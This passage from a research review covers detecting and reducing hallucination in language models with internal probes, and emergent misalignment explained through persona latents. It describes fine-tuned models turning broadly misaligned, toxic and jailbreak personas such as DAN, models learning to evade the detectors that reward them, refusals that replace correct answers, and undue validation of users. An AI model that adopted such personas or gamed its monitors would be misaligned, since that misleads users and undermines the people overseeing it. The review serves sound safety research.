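Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents using half of the entities and ran the steering tests on questions about a separate 40%. This protects against choosing latents that happen to suit particular names, but the test entities were of the same four types. The researchers also examined sentences about other things, including companies, apps, landmarks and fantasy places, but presented these only as examples and did not score them.

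A more demanding test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama, while the known-entity latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. The unknown-entity latent was active more often, as predicted, but in the Gemma models it missed almost half of the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, which would make the latents seem less accurate than they are.

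The move from base to chat models also tested a prediction, because the team found the latents in the base model and then tested them in the chat model. The Llama replication partly succeeded, but one of the two latents did not steer the model as expected. Lindsey and colleagues' best evidence of this kind is the Karpathy error, where features found with one question helped explain a mistake on another. However, this is a single mistake, and their examples were chosen because the method worked on them.

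None of these tests compared the internal signal with what a black-box tester could predict from an entity's popularity. Cheang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for unassociated errors. In Llama, a probe on the activation at the end of the subject's name separated these errors from correct answers with a score of 0.91, while Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87. In Mistral, the probe scored 0.81 and page views 0.84.

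Page views are probably a poor guide to what a model knows about people like Karpathy, who are famous but whose individual papers may be unfamiliar to it. The recognition signal was also misleading in his case, because it helped to switch off Claude's default of declining to answer. The signal was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, and testing many such names would show whether that difference is consistent enough to predict which answers a model will invent.

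## Detecting and reducing hallucination with internal signals and without them

The recognition signal misled Claude about Karpathy, but a detector that uses internal signals can still be useful if it flags false answers more reliably, or with less computation, than a method that uses only the model's output. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

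### Agreement between answers, and stated confidence

If a model has learned a fact, it tends to give the same answer each time someone asks. If it is guessing, its answers tend to vary. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used black-box method, samples several answers and checks whether they support or contradict the first one. Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning and measures how spread out they are:

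H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the samples in each group. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a player was born. If it answers Berlin every time, H is 0. Five answers of Berlin, three of Hamburg and two of Munich give about 1.03, and ten different cities give 2.30.

These methods need no labelled data, but they take a lot of computation. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of 5 to 20 generations per query. They also miss errors that the model repeats, a weakness that *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in SelfCheckGPT. If all ten samples name the same wrong city, H is 0. The model may repeat many of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, since it recalls the wrong fact much as it would a right one.

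An approach that needs less compute is to look for signs of doubt in a single answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging scored only 0.56 as a detector of wrong answers.

Asking a model directly whether its answer contains hallucinations works better for short answers than for long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models judge statements from their own earlier answers. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers and between 0.58 and 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning them on labelled examples helped only marginally.

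The entity-recognition work partly explains such poor self-reports. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given person or work, and it was biased towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent to questions about known entities weakened this bias, and adding the known-entity latent to questions about unknown entities strengthened it slightly. So the recognition signal influences what the model reports, but the general bias towards "yes" hides much of its effect.

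### Probes on long answers

Obeso and colleagues needed labelled examples to train a probe that could flag invented details while a model was still writing a long answer. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out names, dates, citations and similar details in the answers and marked whether it could find support for each. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Labelling mistakes like these limit how well a probe can learn and how accurately anyone can score it.

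The probe gives each token a risk between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into that range. The score for a whole detail is that of its riskiest token, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The table compares this probe with semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's training data included answers to general factual prompts and trivia questions, but no medical conversations or maths problems.

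| Test | Semantic entropy, 8B | Probe, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long factual answers | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers (unfamiliar) | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Maths problems (unfamiliar) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe's lead is large on long answers, including those from the unfamiliar medical setting. On short trivia and maths, whether the probe leads depends on the model. For the 8B model, semantic entropy was slightly better than the probe on maths, and a simple measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token scored 0.938 on trivia, above the probe. That measure needs the model's token probabilities but not its activations or extra answers. The trivia test left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time,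 which probably made it easier for every method.

Even on long answers, the probe is far from dependable. With a threshold that falsely flags 10% of correct details, it caught 59% of the invented ones in the 8B model and 65% in the 70B model. Semantic entropy caught 27% and 39%, respectively. Training the probe together with small additions to the model's weights raised its catch rate to 68–72%, but could change what the model writes.

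The probe adds one small calculation per token to the model's normal run. For long answers, semantic entropy required ten new continuations for every detail, and GPT-4.1 then compared those continuations in pairs. An answer with 60 details would need 600 continuations. Most of the work for the probe comes earlier, in labelling the roughly 25,000 answers the team used to train it.

Those labels make the comparison uneven, since semantic entropy uses none. The fine-tuned self-evaluation also learned from labels but did poorly on long answers, which counts in the probe's favour. However, the team's baselines did not include a separate classifier that learns from the same labels but reads only the text.

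Another of their results suggests that such a classifier might do well. When they ran a probe on text that a different model had written, its score was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The probe cannot detect whether the model that wrote the text recognised a name, so it must respond to what its own model represents about the text. A user could therefore check a closed model's answers by running them through an open model with a probe.

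The gain therefore required labelled activations but not the entity-recognition explanation. Obeso, Ferrando and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, but the later one mentions the recognition latents only as related work. It does not compare them with the probe, so it is unclear whether they would improve it.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

A broader comparison is less favourable to internal methods as a group. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The datasets covered question answering, summaries, maths, code and software tool use. Every detector scored the same answers, and the sampling methods all used the same five extra answers for each question.

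Averaged over all datasets on Llama 3.2 3B, black-box detectors scored 0.661, detectors that use token probabilities 0.665, and detectors that use activations 0.659. Scores varied widely within each group. Among detectors that use activations, MIND scored highest, at 0.755, while one that looks for a consistent direction without any labels scored 0.567. Among black-box detectors, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored highest, at 0.693, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.580. Access to activations raised the best score by about six points, but the benefit depended on how the method used them.

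The size of the advantage also varied by task. When Llama 3.1 8B chose and called software tools, a classifier trained on labelled activations scored 0.932, compared with 0.788 for the best black-box detector. On maths problems with Qwen3 14B, a method that measured how many words the five extra answers shared scored 0.824, and the best internal method scored 0.820. The sampling methods consistently needed more computation, but Li and colleagues found that the extra computation improved detection more on reasoning and code than on question answering.

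This benchmark gives little evidence of how well detectors work on unfamiliar data, because the team split each dataset for training and testing, so trained detectors could learn from questions much like those in the test. The medical and maths results from Obeso and colleagues are better evidence on that point. Scores from the two studies are also hard to combine. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.910 on trivia in one study and averaged 0.625 across eight question-answering datasets in the other, which used different questions and half as many samples. Neither study included the recognition latents.

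### Scoring that stops rewarding guesses

The simplest way to reduce false answers is to train the model to decline more often. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, cited by Ferrando and colleagues, states that adding training examples of refusals improved results on factuality tests. Meta used similar training for Llama 3.1. The method needs no access to activations, but Jung and Gonen found that abstaining on fake concepts correlates with abstaining on real ones, which suggests that it can also teach a model to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

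In a paper from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this training works against other pressures. The first comes from pre-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. For facts like these, the team proved that a base model's error rate is at least about

s

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If a fifth of the examples were such facts, the model would give false answers at least about a fifth of the time. The exact bound subtracts terms that are small when there are many training examples and many possible wrong answers, and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. It does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate,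 but it would not be a calibrated model of its training text.

The second pressure comes from how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure should therefore guess, because guessing earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some made-up content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also often prefer confident answers, and that reward models, which developers use to train chat models, learn this preference.

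Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p − t, so answering is better than declining only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model's expected score is 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 points, so it should decline.

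Earlier researchers had also proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the target should be explicit, and that it should apply to the main benchmarks developers compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh them. The proposal can reduce hallucination only if developers train their models for the new scores. It also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right, and the poor results for stated confidence on long answers cast some doubt on that.

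### Steering and probe-triggered refusals

Steering with the recognition latents, which depends directly on the entity-recognition account, can also make a model decline to answer. Like steering towards refusal of harmful requests, it can block good answers, such as one about a famous player. Ferrando and colleagues measured how often the model declined but did not report how many false answers steering prevented for each correct answer it lost. That figure is needed to compare steering with abstention training.

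A probe's score can instead determine when to intervene. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. Whenever the probe's score for any token passed 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replied that it did not know. They trained the probe together with small changes to the model's weights, using a penalty to keep the model's output close to the original. The table converts their results into percentages of all questions.

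| Model | Right, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

Wrong answers fell by 80–87%, but right answers also fell, by 46–71%. Llama 3.3 70B declined 81% of the questions, up from 24%, and about a fifth of the extra refusals replaced right answers. The team considers this loss of right answers too great for practical use.

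The scoring rule changes how good the intervention looks. On an ordinary benchmark, where wrong answers carry no penalty, the 70B model's score would fall from about 21 points per 100 questions to about 10. If each wrong answer loses one point, the score would rise from about −34 to just above 0, but a model that declined every question would do almost as well.

Here too, the gain needed only a probe trained on labelled text. A threshold on token probabilities or on agreement between samples might also have produced it, but Obeso and colleagues did not test either. SimpleQA has short answers, and on some short-answer tests these signals did nearly as well as the probe. Models also differ widely in how often their training leads them to abstain, and Llama 3.1 8B declined about 90% of the questions without a probe.

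### Training on internal signals

The probe can also help to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Training proceeds in three steps:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates which of them are false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
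3. Two further probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction was a good one. The model's reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

All four probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced, using web search to judge whether claims were true.

The trained system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the model writing more accurately on its own. Another 13 came from withdrawing or correcting claims, and 35 came from inserting these changes while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer. The system also sampled 32 possible corrections each time and kept the one the probes rated best. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so internal signals accounted for much of the improvement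 even without being used as a training reward.

The method suppressed far fewer claims than probe-triggered refusals did. The model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training, 63.4 after training, and 59.1 after training with inserted corrections. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 69.2 to 67.2, and other benchmark scores hardly changed. In the version with one correction per claim, 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were true, though the model could still keep them. In a separate breakdown, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model corrected or properly withdrew 58% of the ones they caught, so it resolved only about a third of all false claims.

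Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with two behavioural alternatives. They asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10, then used either these grades or the probe scores to choose among the same 256 corrections for each false claim. The corrections chosen by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The comparison is fair for choosing a correction, but it involved no training.

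The other alternative was Gemini with web search, which had supplied the labels. Using it to reward the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes. The probes were about 90 times cheaper, but this doesn't show that they train a model that is at least as good.

A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it instead of improving. To make this harder, the team computed the rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. Gemini graded the trained model's answers and found fewer false claims, so the model had not merely learned to get better scores from the probes. But the same grading set-up had produced the probes' training labels, so any consistent mistakes would have affected both the labels and the final grades. The inserted corrections also sometimes caused the rest of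 an answer to break down.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) proposes a related kind of reward for systems that look up documents before answering. Both approaches rely on activations carrying information about whether a claim is true, but not on the more specific account in which recognising a name switches off a default of declining to answer. That account suggests a different remedy, training the model so that recognising a person no longer suppresses refusal when the model doesn't know the requested fact. The studies here do not test this remedy, and they do not compare abstention training with probe-based methods on the same model and questions when both lose the same number of correct answers.

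## Persona latents as an explanation of emergent misalignment

The refusal direction and the recognition signal help explain how a finished model responds to a prompt. Emergent misalignment is a change during training, so an explanation also has to show why examples about one subject affect answers about others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that narrow training on bad examples strengthens characters the model had already learned to imitate in pre-training, some of which behave badly whatever the subject.

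The team first checked that the effect did not depend on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle errors, while copies fine-tuned on correct answers did not.

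Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the team suspects that the broad misbehaviour was already represented in the model and easy to reach. In their written reasoning, the retrained models sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona", AntiGPT or DAN, a character from early ChatGPT jailbreaks.

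### Finding the latents

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal change in five steps:

1. They trained the SAE on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pre-training text, because they expected the representations that matter most to form at that stage.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and measured how much each latent's average strength had risen.
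3. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000, because steering with all 2.1 million would have taken too much computation.
4. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength. For the most effective ones, they then adjusted the strength separately and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
5. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced their misalignment.

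In the fourth step, the team limits incoherent answers to 10%. For example, suppose a latent produces 15% misaligned answers and 3% incoherent ones at a low strength, 40% and 9% at a medium strength, and 55% and 30% at a high strength. The latent's result is 40%, because the high strength produces too many incoherent answers.

The team numbered each latent by its rank in the third step. The latent with the greatest effect on misalignment was number 10, so nine others had risen more after fine-tuning. Another of the final ten was number 573. The team therefore used the rise to find candidates, but chose among them mostly by the steering test.

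| Number | The team's label | Text on which the latent is strongest |
|---:|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic questions and answers |
| 340 | What not to do | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
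| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative of mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down important events |
| 269 | Scathing review | Hostile reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

The toxic persona latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. It also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, which suggests that jailbreaks and bad training can activate the same representation. In chat data, the sarcasm latents activate most strongly on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. The last few entries fit the idea of a bad character less well, and reflective first-person prose has no obvious connection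 with harm.

### How a character could spread bad behaviour

According to Wang and colleagues, a model learns from its pre-training text to write like many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad answers, because this makes those answers more likely. That character also has views on marriage, money and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

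Invented numbers can illustrate how quickly fine-tuning on insecure code could shift a model towards a malicious character. Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to a careful assistant and 1% to a malicious one, and that the malicious one is 50 times as likely to write a given piece of insecure code. If the model updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the malicious character's weight rises to about 34% after one example and about 96% after two. Fine-tuning does not literally follow this rule, but it can also favour the malicious character because that character is more likely to produce the insecure code.

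The same reasoning applies to the control in which users asked for vulnerable code to teach a security class. A careful assistant would write that code too, so the examples are about equally likely from either character, and training on them hardly changes the weights. Betley's team had already suggested much the same explanation from behaviour alone. Wang and colleagues added latents that researchers can measure and intervene on.

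Different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent produced factual errors. Two of the sarcasm latents tended to be more active in models trained on obviously wrong answers, while the understatement latent tended to be more active in models trained on subtly wrong ones. Models trained on obviously wrong answers also gave more satirical or absurd replies, which fits the greater activity in their sarcasm latents.

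The match is only partial, since no single latent's effect matched the mixture of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model. The comparison between sarcasm in fiction and absurd replies used only one training run per dataset. The team noticed the pattern after seeing both the latents and the behaviour, so it isn't yet a successful prediction.

### Chosen latents and random ones in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o's activations, so an independent test has to use other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, from the University of Bonn, repeats the search in four open models. It changes the comparison by fine-tuning one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers from the same field (medicine, law or security). A latent that rises only because the training is about medicine should rise in both copies and cancel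 out.

Training on the harmful answers made every model misaligned. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in activation had no evident connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. In all four models, however, some of them were active on jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation or role play. Latents for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

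The team read descriptions of the latents, picked 126 across the four models that seemed relevant, and used them to steer the well-behaved copies. Only 25 caused misalignment while keeping incoherence within 10%. The table shows the strongest latent in each model and the range of misalignment rates that fine-tuning produced in the three fields.

| Model | Strongest latent | Steering (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
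|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 25.4–35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 16.7–27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 22.9–27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 20.7–26.7 |

For comparison, the team steered each model with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. The average misalignment rate for the random latents was 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the chosen latents. The averages for the chosen latents are low because most of them had no effect. The reported averages exclude Gemma 3, which had the most striking single latent.

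Latents whose descriptions sounded malicious were much more likely to cause malicious answers than other latents whose activation had risen, which confirms that the descriptions are informative. But steering with a latent for harmful jailbreak characters predictably produces a harmful character. The result shows that the latent's label is roughly right, but not that fine-tuning works through that latent.

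How much fine-tuning strengthened a latent did not correlate with how well the latent steered the model. We might expect a correlation if fine-tuning caused misalignment mainly by strengthening the most effective latents. The latents that best caused misalignment were also not always the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that caused it most strongly failed to make the misaligned copies behave well across all three fields, although another Gemma 2 latent brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%. A latent that can cause a behaviour in one copy of a model may therefore not be what causes it in another.

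Strengthening the latents that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. Adding back a Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role lowered the medical model's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Losing the assistant's usual character may therefore contribute as much to emergent misalignment as gaining a malicious one.

### Villains in the training text

If the characters come from pre-training, the text the models learned them from should still activate the latents. The Bonn team measured how strongly each of 23 effective latents activated on a million web documents from an open collection, which stood in for the models' secret training data. The top documents included stories about manipulative villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and opinion pieces full of mockery. Latents for sarcasm activated on documents that shared a tone but covered many subjects.

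The researchers then tried to cause misalignment with this material. For three of the latents, they collected documents that activated them strongly, had a model write a user request for each one, and kept the 1,000 most suitable pairs. In one version, the answer was the original human-written text with only web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by the document.

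The human-written version failed, with a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, in Gemma 3, where 32.1% of answers were incoherent. The synthetic version raised Gemma 3's rate to 10.42%, with 9.6% incoherent. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% when trained on pairs made from Gemma 3's documents, so the effect does not depend on matching the documents to the model. These rates are still well below those from the harmful medical, legal and security answers.

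Some of the effect comes from the synthetic format alone. When the team made pairs from random documents, Gemma 3 reached 3.96%, compared with 10.42% for the chosen documents, and Gemma 2 reached 3.75%, more than half of the 6.25% it reached with the chosen documents. Across models and training settings, the estimated odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the chosen documents as with random ones.

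The simple version of the persona account does not fully explain the results of a related test. Fine-tuning on raw documents increased the activation of the latent used to select them in 21 of 23 cases, but such documents did not reliably make the model misaligned. The team suggests that bad answers in chat format attach an existing character to the role of the assistant, which a villain's monologue does not do. Another possibility is that the human-written text damaged the models too much for any change of character to show. An experiment with human-written questions and answers about the same material could help decide between these explanations, but the team has not run one.

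### A latent for provocation

Selecting latents by how much they rise can miss the ones that matter, as the Bonn results suggest. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed this weakness in the OpenAI method that they had helped to develop. Their alternative, called attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. For a latent with direction d, the estimate at one token is

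δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is low when the model finds the answer likely, so a negative g·d means that more of the latent would make the answer likelier. A latent scores highly only if it has this effect and is also unusually active.

Suppose latent A is 6 above its average, with a gradient of −0.01, and latent B is 1.5 above its average, with a gradient of −0.2. A scores 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and B scores 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Ranking by activity would put A first, but B contributed more to the answer by this estimate. The score approximates the effect of resetting a latent to its average, and it is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over that change.

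Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information and sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two answers and steered with the top 100. More of these latents than of the top 100 ranked by activation changed the rate of misalignment, and the average change was larger. Unlike model diffing, the method needs only one model.

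They repeated the procedure, using 148 pairs of answers, on a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. The same latent, which they called the "provocative" latent, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent they tested in either study. It activated most strongly on heated political argument, and the words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

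This finding complicates the persona account. Agreeing too readily with a user and recommending violence do not look like habits of one character, and the latent seems closer to a tone than to a person. A provocative speaker might do both, but the account rules out little if almost any bad behaviour can be assigned to some character. The finding also shows that the original search, which ranked latents by how much their activation increased, could miss the most influential one.

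### What a causal claim requires

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers who study human-like failures in AI systems should match their claims to their evidence. They separate claims about what a model does, how that behaviour affects the world, and why the model does it. Claims about why a model does something need interventions that change the behaviour as predicted, and tests of other explanations. They cite Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal as a good example because it combined an intervention with checks that the model kept its general abilities.

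Intervention experiments support the persona account. Steering with persona latents can increase or reduce misalignment in several models, and does so far more often than steering with random latents. However, Gupta and colleagues warn that SAEs may pick up statistical regularities in activations that the model does not use, and steering alone cannot rule this out. The case for preferring the persona account to others is weaker, because several other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

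### Erosion, shortcuts and neighbouring concepts

Wang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning on wrong answers misaligned the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no safety training to lose, about as much as the ordinary version. The rival explanation, that fine-tuning wears away safety training, therefore cannot fully account for the misalignment in that experiment.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, looked for both kinds of change in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They found that the drift towards the unaligned state was large but not specific to emergent misalignment, while movement along a persona direction was, and that the two were nearly perpendicular. Like Nadaf, they accept that a persona exists before fine-tuning, but they describe it as a partly shared and structured subspace and argue that training uses it only under some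 conditions.

Their clearest evidence comes from training the 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additions to them, while full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. At low ranks, which allow only very simple additions, LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and moved activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning produced 0.3% and moved them away from it.

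The researchers explain this as a shortcut. A method with little capacity cannot easily learn "write insecure code and change nothing else", so it reduces its training error by strengthening a general character. A method with more capacity can learn the narrow habit directly. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still caused misalignment in more than 20% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between the two datasets to distance within the model's representations, where insecure code is more distant than bad medical advice. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which similarly argues that broad misalignment is the solution with the lower training error.

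Interventions partly supported the persona explanation. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half of the effect did not depend on it. Transferring the direction to another model that shared only pre-training with the first produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

A third result seems to count against the persona account. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate training runs. Steering along random directions left it at or below the usual level. They conclude that with openly harmful data the persona is only one part of a distributed solution. Another reading fits the persona account better. If the training data favours the persona, the model may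 learn a stronger version of it that offsets the steering and remains when the steering stops. All of this evidence comes from one model family, and some experiments used a single training run.

Some components do recur across different training data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by how much each head moved the model towards its misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five of all three copies. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with the original model's reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates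 at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

The final test used only nine prompts, and the answers used to find the directions all came from the medical copy, which may have made the three look more alike. The result still suggests that different bad data can work through shared parts of a network, though it does not show that those parts represent a character.

Minegishi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment that does not involve a persona. As Drake and Eberstadt and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* describe it, fine-tuning data tends to cause emergent misalignment when its SAE latents lie close to latents for toxic content. Because the directions for different concepts overlap, strengthening one concept also strengthens its neighbours. If the direction for bad medical advice has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a toxic direction, moving an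 activation 5 units along the first also moves it 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along the second.

This account overlaps with the persona one. The concepts may be close together because the same characters in the pre-training text combined them. One practical advantage of this account is that researchers can measure the distance between latents before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten latents were closer to one another than those of random latents, as either account would suggest.

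### Characters that blur together

Another proposal is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times per character, with a rating from 0 to 5. The study compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

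Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. The model chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its ratings also became less consistent across repetitions, with a measure of stability falling by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but insecure code adds to it and makes the differences between repeated ratings larger. GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart to the same question in the same role in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, and in two cases after secure code.

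Costa and Vicente checked that this was not a general loss of ability. No model's score on a sample of MMLU questions fell by a statistically detectable amount after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o was always correct on a simple lookup task that used the same response format.

They then looked inside one of the Qwen models, Qwen3-235B, by recording its activations for 1,000 character descriptions. To measure how many directions the differences between characters occupied, they used the participation ratio

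PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along perpendicular directions. If two directions each have a variation of 4, the ratio is 8²/(16 + 16) = 2. If one has 7 and the other 1, it is 8²/(49 + 1) = 1.28, because almost all the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged.

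In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Across all 94 layers, the difference averaged only half a point. Qwen3 is also poorly suited to this test because its answers to ordinary open questions became much less coherent after both kinds of training. The researchers had only one training run of each kind. They did not intervene on the activations, so they showed only a correlation between the smaller ratio and the misalignment.

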